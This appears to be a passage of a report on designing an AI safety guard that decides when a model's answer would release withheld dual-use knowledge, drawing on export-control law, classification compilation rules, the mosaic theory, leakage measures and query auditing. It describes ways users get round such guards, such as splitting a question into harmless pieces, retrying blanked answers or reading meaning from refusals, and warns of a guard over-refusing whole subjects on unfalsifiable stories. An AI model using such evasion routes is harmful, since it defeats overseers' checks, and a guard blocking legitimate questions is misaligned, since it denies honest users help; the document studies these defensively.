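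The constitutional objection has much less force against a guard, because a developer whose model declines to repeat a page hasn't stopped anyone from publishing or reading it. So the department's approach to leaks suits a guard better than it suited the law. If a leak ended the withholding, one disgruntled employee could make the detector process available to every user of the model. A guard should treat a known leak as still withheld, but it shouldn't assume bad faith in a user who pastes a leaked page, since they may not realise what it is. The case for withholding weakens over time, and once ordinary textbooks repeat the leaked process, withholding it protects very little.

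### Published files that stay controlled

The EAR definition has two exceptions for material that remains controlled even after publication, one of which covers certain encryption software. A published encryption program stays under the EAR unless it is publicly available object code (the form a computer runs) and the matching source code (the form programmers write) meets separate conditions. The exception applies only to software, so a textbook chapter that explains the same cipher in full counts as published under the ordinary rule.

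The EU's list, by contrast, exempts public-domain software with no exception for encryption, although encryption programs can't use a neighbouring exemption for software sold in shops. Governments that work from the same international list therefore disagree on whether publishing a working encryption program should exempt it.

*Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020) created the other exception, which covers firearm files. Software or technology for producing a controlled firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that houses the firing mechanism), remains controlled when someone posts it on the internet in an electronic format ready for use in a computer-controlled machine tool, 3D printer or similar equipment. The exception doesn't cover a printed drawing of a receiver in a magazine. A machinist working from the drawing would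 still have to plan the cuts and program the tool, and the file removes that work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) rolled back other export controls on firearms, but this exception was still in force in August 2026.

In both cases, as with the camera, the form of the information and how ready it is to use matter as well as its content. Suppose a published article describes how an oven should heat and cool a batch of detectors, and a user pastes it in and asks for a program to run that cycle on a particular oven. Every temperature is already in the article, so the user isn't asking for a secret. But the program would replace skilled work that the article leaves to its reader. The guard should consider how much of that work would remain after the reply. If almost none would, the fact that the temperatures are public is a weak reason to release the program.

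### The Dutch bird-flu paper

In 2013, a Dutch court had to decide whether the European exemptions covered a scientific paper. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had announced the results of laboratory work on bird flu two years earlier and wanted to publish them in the American journal *Science*. A US advisory board first asked for some methods to be left out, then recommended publishing a revised version. At that point the Dutch government required an export licence, because the virus was on the EU's dual-use list and sending the manuscript to *Science* would take the technology out of the EU.

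Fouchier told NPR (*Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo*, 2012) that *Science* would have a right under the US Constitution to publish the paper as soon as he formally submitted it. The Dutch government therefore had to act before submission. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest and received it on 27 April 2012. The dispute over whether he had needed one then went to court.

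Enemark (2017) reports in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* that Fouchier's lawyer relied on both European exemptions. The lawyer argued that the methods were in the public domain because other scientists had already described them, and that the work was basic scientific research because its only aim was to understand the virus better.

The district court rejected both arguments in September 2013. It read the exemptions narrowly because it considered preventing the spread of weapons a priority of the regulation. It found that the study went beyond known methods, because the team had selected and described in detail the changes that produced the result. The court also treated *Science*'s interest in the paper as a sign that the findings were new. On basic research, it held that the work had a practical goal and that individual researchers can't decide for themselves whether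 their research is basic. The court reasoned that states otherwise couldn't meet their United Nations obligation to stop biological weapons from spreading.

Fouchier had not helped his case by describing the work in different ways. In an interview for Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch researcher on science and security, recalled that Fouchier called it fundamental research in the licence dispute but elsewhere presented it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. This would have mattered less under the US rules, which allow applied research to qualify as fundamental.

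In 2015 the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on procedural grounds. Fouchier had received the licence he asked for, so he had suffered no damage and the district court should not have heard the case. The appeal judges did not decide whether either exemption applied. Van der Bruggen said the common opinion was that Dutch researchers must still ask for a licence, and that anyone who objects should go to court before applying.

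The district court's reasoning therefore has no legal force, but its treatment of the public domain is sound. Someone who claims that an answer is public has to show that this particular answer is, because a choice among known methods can itself be new. Publication also counted against Fouchier's argument, since *Science* would have had little reason to print the paper if everything in it had already been available. A guard can't similarly infer from a user's question that the answer isn't public, because people constantly ask chatbots for things they could look up.

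Enemark's main complaint is that the government could only refuse the licence or allow publication in full. He proposes a third option, a permit to send the findings to named people who need them, which resembles trusted access. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, an article on a later virology controversy, points out that US export control applies to research findings that nobody has published openly. If the paper had left out its methods, sharing them with foreign health researchers could therefore have required a US licence.

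### "It is already on the internet"

Fouchier and two colleagues also made the broader argument that people with bad intentions didn't need their paper, because methods for making similar viruses were already widely published. Chatbot users often make the same argument about their own questions, and it deserves a serious answer. Students, journalists and engineers are entitled to read what is public, and a developer would find it hard to justify a model that won't discuss a library book. If a search returns the full answer in a minute, a refusal delays a smuggler by only that minute, while denying every honest user the help they came for.

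Published text alone may also give limited help. According to *A Holistic Assessment*, a paper's methods section generally describes the path the researchers took without giving step-by-step instructions, so it is mainly useful to people with experience. Enemark cites Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's finding that an organisation's structure and management greatly affect whether it can use the knowledge it acquires.

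These points are better arguments for publishing a paper than for answering a question about it. If a published method mainly helps experts, a novice still needs someone to explain it, fill in what the paper leaves out and work out why the first attempt failed. A chatbot can do much of this by answering follow-up questions, though it can't supply a well-run factory or hands-on skill.

Enemark's own reply to the argument concerns the work of putting information together. Publication, he writes, also serves to assemble and package scattered information, which can otherwise take a reader much time and skill. A language model can do this for anyone, on request and at whatever level they ask for. The useful comparison is therefore between two situations of the same user:

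help added by the reply = what the user can do with it − what the user could do with public sources and ordinary effort

The difference is close to zero for a fact that every textbook contains, but it could be months of work for a detector process scattered across forty papers, several of which are wrong.

Export officials have also treated help separately from information. The State Department's 2015 draft would have controlled some help given to foreigners on military equipment, even if it involved no technical data. Installing a dashboard radio in a military vehicle would not have been controlled, because it requires no changes except to make the radio fit. Installing a civil engine in a destroyer that had to be modified to take it would have been controlled as "integration". That help would have needed approval even if every fact about the engine came from a public catalogue.

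### Four questions for the guard

All of this matters to a guard only when an answer falls within a list entry. The guard can then ask four questions.

The guard needs to check whether the specific answer is public, because a hundred articles about microbolometers may not include a particular baking temperature. The best evidence is a page the guard can read, either pasted by the user or fetched by a search tool. The guard's memory is weaker evidence, because it may attribute a fact to the wrong source or, if the developer filtered the training text, have no record of the page. The EAR definition sensibly counts a paywalled article as public if anyone can pay for access, but not a forum that admits only approved members.

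A single copy in an open library is enough to meet the legal exemptions for public information, even if the user couldn't find it with ordinary effort. A guard has reason to be stricter and check whether the user could find it, because the law protects the right to circulate the book, whereas the guard decides whether the model should retrieve the page. A user who pastes in the page has already found it. Otherwise, a practical test is whether a few searches turn up the answer using only words the user has already used. If the search works only with a technical term the user doesn't know, supplying that term is part of the help.

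The exemptions apply to public information whether or not it is correct, but the difference matters a great deal to someone trying to build a detector. Suppose a hobbyists' forum gives five temperatures for the same step and a user asks which one works. The reply "the third" repeats a number already on the page, yet it could save a smuggler several failed batches. The guard should treat such a confirmation as new information. It also has to treat questions about all five temperatures alike, because refusing to discuss only the correct one would identify it.

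One test is whether the reply adds selection, correction or adaptation to the public material. The ITAR have a similar test for technical data that an exporter sends again to the same recipient. *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires no new licence for a revised copy if the revisions are "solely editorial" and add nothing to the content. By that standard, a model may correct the spelling in a pasted article but not an oven temperature it gives. Translation is harder to place because it leaves the content alone but opens it to someone who couldn't otherwise read it. If ordinary translation software would do the job, the model's version probably adds little.

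Here is how the questions might apply to requests that fall within the camera's detector entry:

| Request | Specific answer public? | Easy to find? | Reliable? | What the reply adds | Treat as public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restate a step that a standard textbook gives in full | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Yes |
| Shorten a public article that the user has pasted in | Yes | Yes, the user has it | Unknown | Nothing, if the model corrects no errors | Yes |
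| Supply a step that appears only in an obscure thesis | Yes | No | Probably | The search | No |
| Pick the right temperature from five on a forum | Yes | Yes | No | Confirmation | No |
| Turn a public article into a program for the user's oven | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adaptation | No |
| Explain a leaked factory manual | No, because the release was unauthorised | Perhaps | Probably | Explanation | No |

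The thesis is the most debatable of these. It would clearly count as public under the law, and a historian of technology could reasonably object to a refusal. If the step contributes little to a working detector, the guard could let it through. The case for refusal is stronger with the leaked manual because the developer has a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on how much this one user would gain.

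A developer can make the first three questions easier to answer by having experts record, for each entry, which steps are in print, where, and how trustworthy the source is. The record needs dates, because a step that appeared in only one thesis last year may be in a textbook now. It should be kept in the experts' confidential notes rather than the published entry. Even a complete record covers only individual answers, and a user may be able to combine twenty textbook answers into something that isn't in any textbook.

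## Judging pieces that are harmless apart and hazardous together

Officials who handle government secrets have the same problem with documents. A report can contain nothing secret on any single page, yet a careful reader can still learn something from it that the government wants to protect. The US classification system, which marks information as secret and limits who may see it, has a rule for such sets of harmless items, called compilations. The rule is a good starting point for a guard, but critics have complained that the reasoning behind it can justify hiding almost anything.

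### The compilation rule

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs how US agencies classify national security information. Under section 1.7(e), officials may classify a group of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship". That association or relationship must meet the order's standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

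Suppose a purchasing record shows the week in which a laboratory replaced an oven, and a test log shows the week in which its thermal detectors began to work. Side by side, they suggest that the old oven was the problem, which neither document mentions. If K(S) stands for everything a competent reader can work out from a set of documents S, the rule looks for a conclusion r such that

r is in K(record + log), but not in K(record) or K(log).

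Volume alone doesn't satisfy this. An official can't classify a thousand pages on firefighters' cameras unless someone can say what r is.

An authorised official must also determine that releasing the conclusion could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The conclusion must concern one of eight subjects, such as weapons systems or scientific matters relating to national security. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify something, it stays unclassified. These standards apply only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so an official can't use the rule to classify a hobbyist's folder of magazine articles.

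NASA's regulation on compilations, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 1203.302*, repeats the rule and adds that a compilation consists of "pre-existing" unclassified items. That definition doesn't cover new information, which chatbots often produce. If a model calculates an oven setting that appears in none of the user's documents, the guard can compare that setting directly with the list entry. The guard needs a compilation rule only when every piece of the answer would pass on its own.

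An official who classifies information must record a concise reason, which must at least cite the subject category. For a compilation, a category such as "scientific matters" is not enough, because it doesn't identify the association that makes the whole classified. The marks on separate paragraphs don't identify it either, since each paragraph is unclassified on its own. A colleague who later wants to release half of the report therefore can't tell whether that half is safe. The order also lets officials omit the reason if stating it would reveal other classified information. A guard has the same difficulty when it explains a refusal.

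Few officials have the authority to decide that information is secret in the first place. Agencies put those decisions into written classification guides, which a responsible official must approve personally, and other staff apply the guides to new documents. A guard is like those staff, so it may recognise a new route to a listed outcome but can't add outcomes to the list. Government employees who find information that seems to need classifying, but lack the authority to classify it, must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. A guard could likewise report an unlisted combination to the developer's experts, but it would have to answer the user long before they replied.

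The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' undated guide, *Exemption 1*, describes the 2009 order as the current one. In June 2023, the American Society of Access Professionals' training slides, *Exemption 1* (2023), still covered "Classification Based on Compilation Theory" for staff who handle requests for government records. A president can replace the order at any time, but its test would remain just as useful to a guard.

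Export control can reach similar cases through its ordinary definitions. Suppose an engineer reads twelve public articles and works out which baking schedule suits a particular coating. On a plain reading of the EAR, the articles are exempt, but the match between schedule and coating is unpublished, so the next question is whether it is "required" for a working detector. The Dutch district court reasoned similarly about the bird-flu paper when it treated a selection among known methods as new. Unlike the compilation rule, export control also covers private companies and citizens.

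### The Progressive's article

The US government once tried to apply the idea of a compilation to a private citizen. In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article about how a hydrogen bomb works for the magazine *The Progressive*. An editor asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant portion was secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine declined, and the government sued.

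The Act protects "all data concerning" the design and manufacture of atomic weapons unless officials have declassified it, no matter who gathered the data. Morland and the magazine argued that the article contained only public information, which any diligent person could find. The government replied that the article had a core of information nobody had published. It also made the bolder legal claim that it could censor public information "if when drawn together, synthesized and collated" the information threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

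In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), District Judge Warren barred the magazine from publishing the disputed parts while the case continued. He relied mainly on his finding that the article contained concepts that were vital to the weapon and that he couldn't find in public sources. In his formal findings, he accepted that the disputed parts also contained information from "scattered public sources", but he considered the article more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything in print.

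Warren also gave weight to the skill needed to assemble the information, even when the facts were public. Morland had needed enough expertise to tell relevant information from irrelevant, and to ask the right questions or make the right guesses. Readers of the finished article would not need that expertise. As an example of this skill, Warren cited G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph published in *Life* magazine.

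Warren didn't think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would still need a large industry and a group of capable scientists. He feared that it would save time by offering "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He recalled that a French team of physicists in the late 1930s overlooked a point that now seems elementary, and that no other nuclear physicist noticed the oversight for about a year. A guard therefore can't judge an answer by how difficult it looks, because one obvious-sounding sentence may save a year for someone who hasn't thought of it.

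The magazine asked Warren to reconsider his order in June, after newspapers and other magazines had printed more on the subject. It had also emerged that officials had mistakenly declassified two secret reports, which the public could read in a library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory. Warren kept the order in place. He held that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, and he couldn't tell whether any foreign government had seen them. He also saw "a distinct and marked difference" between specifying the three concepts a designer needs and mentioning many that may or may not matter, as the press articles had. A reply that picks the right oven temperature differs in the same way from a forum that gives five.

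Another of Warren's arguments is a poor model for a guard. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but the damage could be repaired later, whereas wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. This "disparity of risk" argument favours secrecy whenever someone can describe a catastrophe, however little the information contributes to it. It is also hard to reconcile with the executive order, under which significant doubt counts against classification. When the possible harm is severe, a guard has good reason to act on a less certain link between the information and the harm, but it must still identify that link. Otherwise, it would refuse nearly every question on a withheld subject.

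No higher court decided whether Warren was right. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, and the magazine printed the article in November 1979, as Parker (2009) recounts in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated 1 October, records only that the appeal was "dismissed". Parker regards Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent for classification cases. It is a weak one because it supported only a temporary order. Warren also believed that at least one of the three concepts was unpublished, so he never had to decide whether the government may censor an article made entirely of public facts.

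### Rebuilding secrets from open sources

Warren's reasoning depended on how hard the pieces are to assemble, and an American weapons laboratory had already tested that. In the spring of 1964, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a government with limited resources could design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. Working only from openly available sources, a handful of young physicists produced a design for a "credible nuclear weapon" within three years, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the project.

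The quality of the design is less certain. The physicists presented it to people with security clearances and, according to the Nuclear Museum, judged that they had succeeded because the civilian officials were "stunned" and the scientists were not surprised. A critique in the original report was less favourable. The laboratory's detailed calculations, made with computer codes the group didn't have, differed from some of the group's results. Censors have removed so much of the critique that outsiders can't tell how serious the differences were.

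Even with that doubt, the experiment is fair evidence that capable people can rebuild much of what a government withholds. But the work took trained physicists years, and a model that assembles the pieces for a user removes much of the need for that skill and time.

### The mosaic theory and its critics

American courts call the reasoning behind compilations the mosaic theory, because tiles that show nothing individually form a picture together. Government lawyers have used it since the 1970s in disputes under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records.

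Some mosaic arguments are specific enough that an opponent can check the inference and challenge it. A 1982 note by the U.S. Department of Justice describes a case in which a court let the Navy withhold the total quantities of prescription drugs dispensed by the doctor's office that serves Congress. The records named no patients, but the argument was that someone who knew what each drug treats could use the totals to learn about particular patients' care. The case was under appeal at the time, and the inference from a total to one person's illness looks shaky.

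Other mosaic arguments are made without naming any step. David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, criticised them in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, a 2005 *Yale Law Journal* article. In the abstract, reprinted in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, he accepts that the theory is "essentially valid" but says that agencies have applied it in ways that are unfalsifiable and open to abuse. He argues that judges should examine such claims more closely.

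In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* (2005), Pozen said that some harmless information does become dangerous when combined with other information, but that this argument "could be extended to apply to pretty much anything". It is almost impossible to rebut, because the government can point to unknown adversaries who might use the information in unknown ways. Pozen also noted that people always combine what they read with what they already know, which makes every case essentially a mosaic case.

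Pozen's worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings to the public and the press, arguing that information from them might add up to a threat. The court accepted this without considering what might come out in any particular hearing, and said that it couldn't see the mosaic itself. Pozen found it crazy that a court should consider itself less able than anyone else to see how the pieces fit together. The executive order is stricter when an agency wants to classify undisclosed information after someone has requested it. A senior official then has to take part in or direct the decision, document by document.

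By Pozen's count, the government had lost only one records case in which it used the theory. In that case, *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter wanted summary statistics on the FBI's use of search warrants that don't require it to notify the target immediately. The government argued that adversaries could study the pattern and adjust. The court analysed the argument for itself, found it too weak and ordered the release. As Pozen acknowledged, the government wins most national-security cases anyway, so its record of wins is not strong evidence that the theory misleads judges. His better evidence is the reasoning in the deportation case, where nobody had to explain what the pieces would reveal together.

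Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, says that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that lawyers usually offer it as an argument. Harmless facts can combine into something dangerous, but this is true of facts in general, so it gives no reason to withhold any particular one.

A reasoning guard could easily make the same mistake. If a developer asks a language model whether an answer might contribute to something dangerous, the model can nearly always construct a story in which it does. For example, the guard might refuse to tell a fire instructor how much of a room a camera covers, because that information helps someone choose a camera and the camera could go on a rifle. The story is coherent and no one can disprove it, so a policy that lets the guard block whatever "could be combined with other information" would block the whole subject.

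Mosaic claims can be tested, however. In a 2019 appeal opinion, Judge Williams recalled a 1982 article by William Webster, then director of the FBI, on "seemingly innocuous" information released under the Freedom of Information Act. Webster described Operation Mosaic, a test of the mosaic theory that the bureau had run. A developer could run its own test by giving a set of fragments to two groups of capable engineers, including the disputed answer for only one group, and comparing how far they get. Zhao and colleagues did something close to this when they gave models hints about algorithms the models had unlearned. Such a test takes far too long for a live conversation, but experts could use it when deciding which steps to record in the notes for a list entry.

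### A three-part test for a missing link

The reply to Pozen is to make whoever claims a mosaic commit to details that could turn out to be wrong. Before a guard withholds an answer because of what it would complete, it should have to state three things:

1. **The combined result.** Which outcome in a list entry would the user reach, or come much closer to?
2. **The missing link.** What does this answer add that joins the pieces the user already has? It could be a fact, a match between two facts, an order of steps or a correction.
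3. **Why the link is not already available.** Why couldn't the user get it from their own documents, an easy search or ordinary competence?

If the guard can't complete all three, its compilation argument fails, and it should judge the answer on its own. The parts follow the executive order fairly closely, since officials too must identify an association that is worth protecting and that the separate items don't reveal. The main change is in the comparison. The order compares the whole set with its individual items, and Warren compared Morland's article with everything in print. A guard should use the same baseline as for public answers, which is what this user can already do. Let H be what the user holds or could easily find, a the answer and R the listed outcome. The answer supplies a missing link if

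R is out of reach with H, but within reach, or much closer, with H + a.

The guard should also apply the "required" test to the link. Otherwise anything the user still lacked would count, and the second part of the test would again allow the mosaic argument.

The label also depends on the order in which the user asks. If a working array takes five unpublished facts and the user has four, the fifth is the missing link, whichever fact it is. A student who has none of the five and asks for that same fact first may well get an answer. Treating the two users differently is consistent because H differs between them, and so does what the answer would do for them.

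A language model can fill in a three-part form with plausible nonsense, but a reviewer can check what the guard wrote. If the guard writes that no textbook gives the link, the reviewer can look in textbooks. The test lets through any dangerous combination that neither the guard nor the experts have recognised. The classification system has the same limitation, because it requires an official who can identify or describe the damage. If the guard could act on dangers it can't describe, nobody could tell its good refusals from its bad ones.

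### Two questions about a failed batch

Suppose a user trying to make a thermal detector pastes three documents into a conversation: a public article comparing several coatings, a public thesis on several baking schedules, and the user's own test log, in which 30,720 of a detector's 76,800 elements respond to heat. Suppose also that the developer's experts have noted that detectors work only when the coating and the schedule match, and that no published source lists the matching pairs.

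The user asks which of the schedules goes with the second coating. A one-line answer would name a single public schedule, and a guard that checked each piece separately would find nothing to withhold. But the answer would reveal a relationship that neither document contains.

The same user then asks what share of the elements responded, and whether that is better than the 35% in the previous batch. This question may look more suspicious because the results are real and the user is making a controlled detector. The answer is 30,720 ÷ 76,800 = 40%, an improvement of five percentage points.

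| | Which schedule goes with the second coating? | What share of the elements responded? |
|---|---|---|
| Combined result | A working detector array | A working detector array |
| Missing link | The match between the coating and the schedule | None, because the share measures the failure without explaining it |
| Why it is not already available | The article doesn't discuss baking, the thesis tested other coatings, and the experts know of no published match | It is available to anyone who can divide |
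| Label | Supplies withheld knowledge | Allowed |

Small changes would reverse either label. If a standard textbook gave the match, the coating question would fail the third part and the guard should allow the answer. If the user asked what the pattern of dead elements reveals about the baking, the model would be diagnosing the fault, and its diagnosis could well be the missing link. The first label also depends heavily on the experts' note, without which the guard would probably treat the question as a choice between public recipes and allow the answer.

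A user who expects a refusal can ask how much heat each coating tolerates, one coating at a time, then ask how hot each schedule gets, and match the two lists themselves.

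## Keeping count across many questions

A guard that judges each question separately can approve a series of questions whose answers together reveal the withheld information. Unlike an official applying the compilation rule, who has all the documents, a guard often has only a single message. Its missing-link test fails if it doesn't have the model's earlier answers to the same user.

A guard can keep a running total instead, but the number of questions is a poor thing to count. It would penalise a fire instructor who asks fifty questions about lenses and smoke, and miss a user who needs only three to get the withheld information.

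### A measure of what leaks

A better thing to count is how much the answers improve the user's guess at the withheld knowledge. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, call this "impermissible information leakage" and define it for a whole series of questions. With logarithms to base 2, which give a result in bits, the expected leakage L is

L = Σₕ P(h) × Σₐ p(a | h) × log₂ [ p(a | h) ÷ p(a) ], where a runs over the answers in A.

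- **k** is the number of questions the user asks.
- **h** is one possible record of those k questions and the replies to them, and **P(h)** is the chance that this record results.
- **A** is the set of answers that would give the user withheld knowledge.
- **p(a)** is how strongly the user believes answer a beforehand, and **p(a | h)** is how strongly they believe it after reading the record h.

The developer chooses a limit, ε, and requires L ≤ ε for any k questions and for every starting belief it wants to guard against. Only answers in A count, so becoming certain of something permissible adds nothing to the total.

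Suppose the developer has withheld one camera setting, and a user knows that it is one of 16 equally likely values. Finding it takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information. Each harmless answer rules out half of the remaining values, which gives away one bit, and the guard allows any answer that leaks up to 1.5 bits. After three answers, two values remain, each with a probability of 1/2. If A contains all 16 candidates, the leakage is

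2 × 1/2 × log₂ (1/2 ÷ 1/16) = 3 bits.

| Answer | Values left if the model answers | Chance of a correct guess | Total leaked | Limit of 1.5 bits per answer | Limit of 2 bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 1/8 | 1 bit | Allowed | Allowed |
| Second | 4 | 1/4 | 2 bits | Allowed | Allowed |
| Third | 2 | 1/2 | 3 bits | Allowed | Refused |
| Fourth | 1 | Certain | 4 bits | Allowed | Refused |

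The per-answer limit never takes effect, even though three answers raise the user's chance of guessing correctly from 1/16 to 1/2. A cumulative limit of 2 bits stops the user while four values are still possible.

The running total changes if A contains only the true setting, which is how Glukhov and colleagues treat multiple-choice questions. It is 0.125 bits after the first answer, 0.5 after the second, 1.5 after the third and 4 after the fourth, so more than half of the leakage comes from the fourth answer. This measure is more lenient towards someone who asks a couple of related questions and stops. But it understates the harm if wrong guesses are easy to recover from, because a manufacturer with two settings left can try both.

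### Why limiting each answer is not enough

Glukhov and colleagues prove that a limit on each answer does imply a limit on the total:

L after k answers ≤ kε + D.

D measures how much the replies depend on one another once the secret is taken into account. In the 16-value case, D is zero because each reply is a fixed fact about the setting. Three answers at 1.5 bits each could therefore leak at most 4.5 bits, but this limit is no help because the whole secret is only 4 bits.

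D matters when pieces of information reveal nothing separately but reveal something together. Suppose the setting is a position on a 16-step dial, and a reference mark is equally likely to be at any step. One reply gives the distance from the mark to the setting, and another gives the position of the mark. Either reply alone leaves all 16 settings equally likely and so leaks 0 bits, but together they leak all 4 bits. A guard therefore has to work out what the replies reveal jointly, because adding up their separate leakage would give zero.

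Simple addition can also overcount. A user who asks the same question twice learns only one bit, and counting two would penalise people who forgot the answer or wanted a clearer explanation.

### The cost in useful answers

The proof assumes a guard with no memory, since a user can start a new conversation that carries nothing over from the last one. To keep the total low, such a guard has to be strict with every answer. Glukhov and colleagues describe one way to do this, called randomised response: the guard passes on the real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as a blank. To keep each reply within ε,

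t = ε ÷ (the most that any single answer could leak), up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the developer wants to limit the leakage to 2 bits over 20 questions about the camera setting, and no answer can leak more than one bit. Each reply may then leak 0.1 bits on average, so t = 0.1 and the guard blanks nine answers out of ten. This reduces the model's usefulness on those questions by the same proportion, for honest and dishonest users alike. A guard with a memory can meet the same limit by answering the first two questions in full and refusing later ones that would reveal more. The main argument for keeping records is therefore that they let a guard give full answers to people who ask only a few questions.

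Randomised response also limits only the average. A user who asked 20 such questions and repeated any that came back blank would have about a 13% chance of getting four or more real answers, which is enough to identify the setting. A developer who cares about each user rather than the average needs a hard limit on the total.

Any method makes answers somewhat less useful. Glukhov and colleagues prove an upper limit on what an honest user can learn from an answer. The limit consists of ε, whatever part of the user's question the withheld answer wouldn't settle, and whatever the reply teaches about permissible matters. A student of lens design may lose almost nothing, because knowing the detector process wouldn't answer their questions anyway. An engineer working on detectors can lose more, because what they want to know overlaps with what the developer has withheld.

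Nobody can calculate L for a real detector process, because the process isn't one of 16 values and the user's prior beliefs are unknown. If the experts' notes list the decisive facts for each entry, the guard can keep a rougher count by recording which of those facts the model has already supplied, in any conversation, and limiting the total. Answers to the fire instructor's fifty questions would supply none of the listed facts.

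This count includes only the information the model has added. A user who has already used a textbook to narrow the setting to two values needs only one more bit, which a limit of 2 bits would allow. The guard therefore still has to apply the missing-link test to each answer, treating the record of earlier answers as part of what the user already has.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

Suppose the user asks whether the setting is exactly 7. A "no" rules out one of the 16 possible values and leaks less than a tenth of a bit, while a "yes" reveals the setting. A guard that checks the true answer before deciding would allow the "no" and block the "yes", so the user could infer from a refusal that the setting is 7.

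A limit on expected leakage doesn't block this question, because a truthful answer leaks only about 0.34 bits on average over the 16 possible settings, well under the limit of 1.5. Whatever the setting is, the guard has to make the same choice to answer or refuse.

Database designers faced the same problem long before chatbots existed. A statistical database lets people ask for totals, averages and maximums but protects the individual records behind them. As Shmatikov explains to students in *Query Auditing*, the database's auditor, the program that approves or denies each query, must check whether the new answer combined with all the earlier ones would reveal a protected value. An offline auditor checks a finished list of queries for breaches that have already happened, while an online auditor decides whether to allow each query before it is answered.

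Suppose a camera factory lets an outside analyst ask for the highest yield in a group of batches, but not for the yield of any one batch. The analyst learns that the highest yield among batches A, B and C is 40%, then asks for the highest among A and B. If it is also 40%, the answer doesn't reveal which batch has that yield. If it is lower, C must be the batch with 40%. If an auditor denies the query only in the second case, the denial itself reveals C's yield.

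Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013), in *Denials leak information*, call the solution simulatable auditing. The auditor decides using only what the user already knows: the earlier queries, the earlier answers and the new query. Because the auditor never consults the true answer, the user could have predicted the denial and learns nothing from it. The drawback is that the auditor has to deny a query whenever some possible answer would reveal too much, even if the true one wouldn't. It therefore refuses to give the analyst the maximum of A and B in both cases.

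Later work extended the idea to other kinds of release. Deng, in *Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases*, applied it to tables of individual records blurred to protect privacy, where denying an unsafe request may also be unsafe. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposed a method for mixed queries, including sums, maximums and minimums. Numerical databases are much simpler than conversations, because an auditor can work out exactly which values remain possible. A guard can apply the same principle to conversations, but the proof does not hold for them.

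The principle limits how a guard should use the draft answer and the experts' confidential notes. Both help it recognise withheld knowledge, but a refusal based on them can reveal what they contain. As with the five temperatures on the hobbyists' forum, the guard should refuse to match a baking schedule to a coating either for all the coatings or for none, because refusing only for the one that works would identify it. A refusal based on the published list entry reveals much less, since anyone can read the entry.

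### Neither confirming nor denying

Public bodies follow a similar principle when they answer requests for official information. *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*, from the UK's information regulator, the ICO, explains that an authority may decline to say whether it holds something, so that nobody can infer from the reply whether it does. An authority can use this response even when it holds nothing, because otherwise the response would amount to an admission that the information existed.

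For a guard, the equivalent is to refuse a request for the detector process whether or not the model's draft is correct.

Refusing to confirm or deny works only if officials do it consistently. In an example from the Isle of Man Government's *Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (2017), an authority tells a requester that it doesn't hold some information, then neither confirms nor denies holding it when asked again. The requester may conclude that the authority has since acquired it. The Jersey Office of the Information Commissioner's *When to refuse to confirm or deny* therefore tells authorities to give the same response every time someone asks for that type of information.

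In one case in the ICO guidance, the Greater London Authority refused to say whether the Mayor of London had an official car, because either answer could help someone planning to attack him. The ICO agreed. In another, a tribunal upheld the Ministry of Defence's refusal to say whether it held information on a list of advanced weapons. An enemy would benefit from learning either that Britain had a weapon or that it lacked one.

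Consistency makes the protected class larger, however. The Cabinet Office refused to say whether it held certain information about climate change, arguing that the answer would show hostile actors how much priority the subject had in national security planning. The regulator, the ICO, accepted this, although it recognised a strong public interest in knowing. The argument resembles the mosaic theory and could cover almost any subject a security council might discuss. The ICO treats such refusals as exceptions and says that authorities should usually be able to confirm or deny whether they hold information. A guard should similarly limit the protected class to the information in the list entry and enough related information that a refusal doesn't reveal the right answer, rather than include the whole subject of thermal cameras.

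### What developers monitor now

The largest developers have begun to monitor activity across conversations, but they have published more about why they do it than about how well it works. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that search for unsafe patterns across conversations, as well as monitors that check individual messages. An account that reaches a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review, and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may also act on dual-use activity when it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation towards harm.

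OpenAI may respond by watching the account more closely, blocking more of its requests, suggesting that the user apply for trusted access, or removing access to the most advanced biological and cybersecurity capabilities. In more serious cases it suspends or bans the account. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach a safety identifier to each of their own users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

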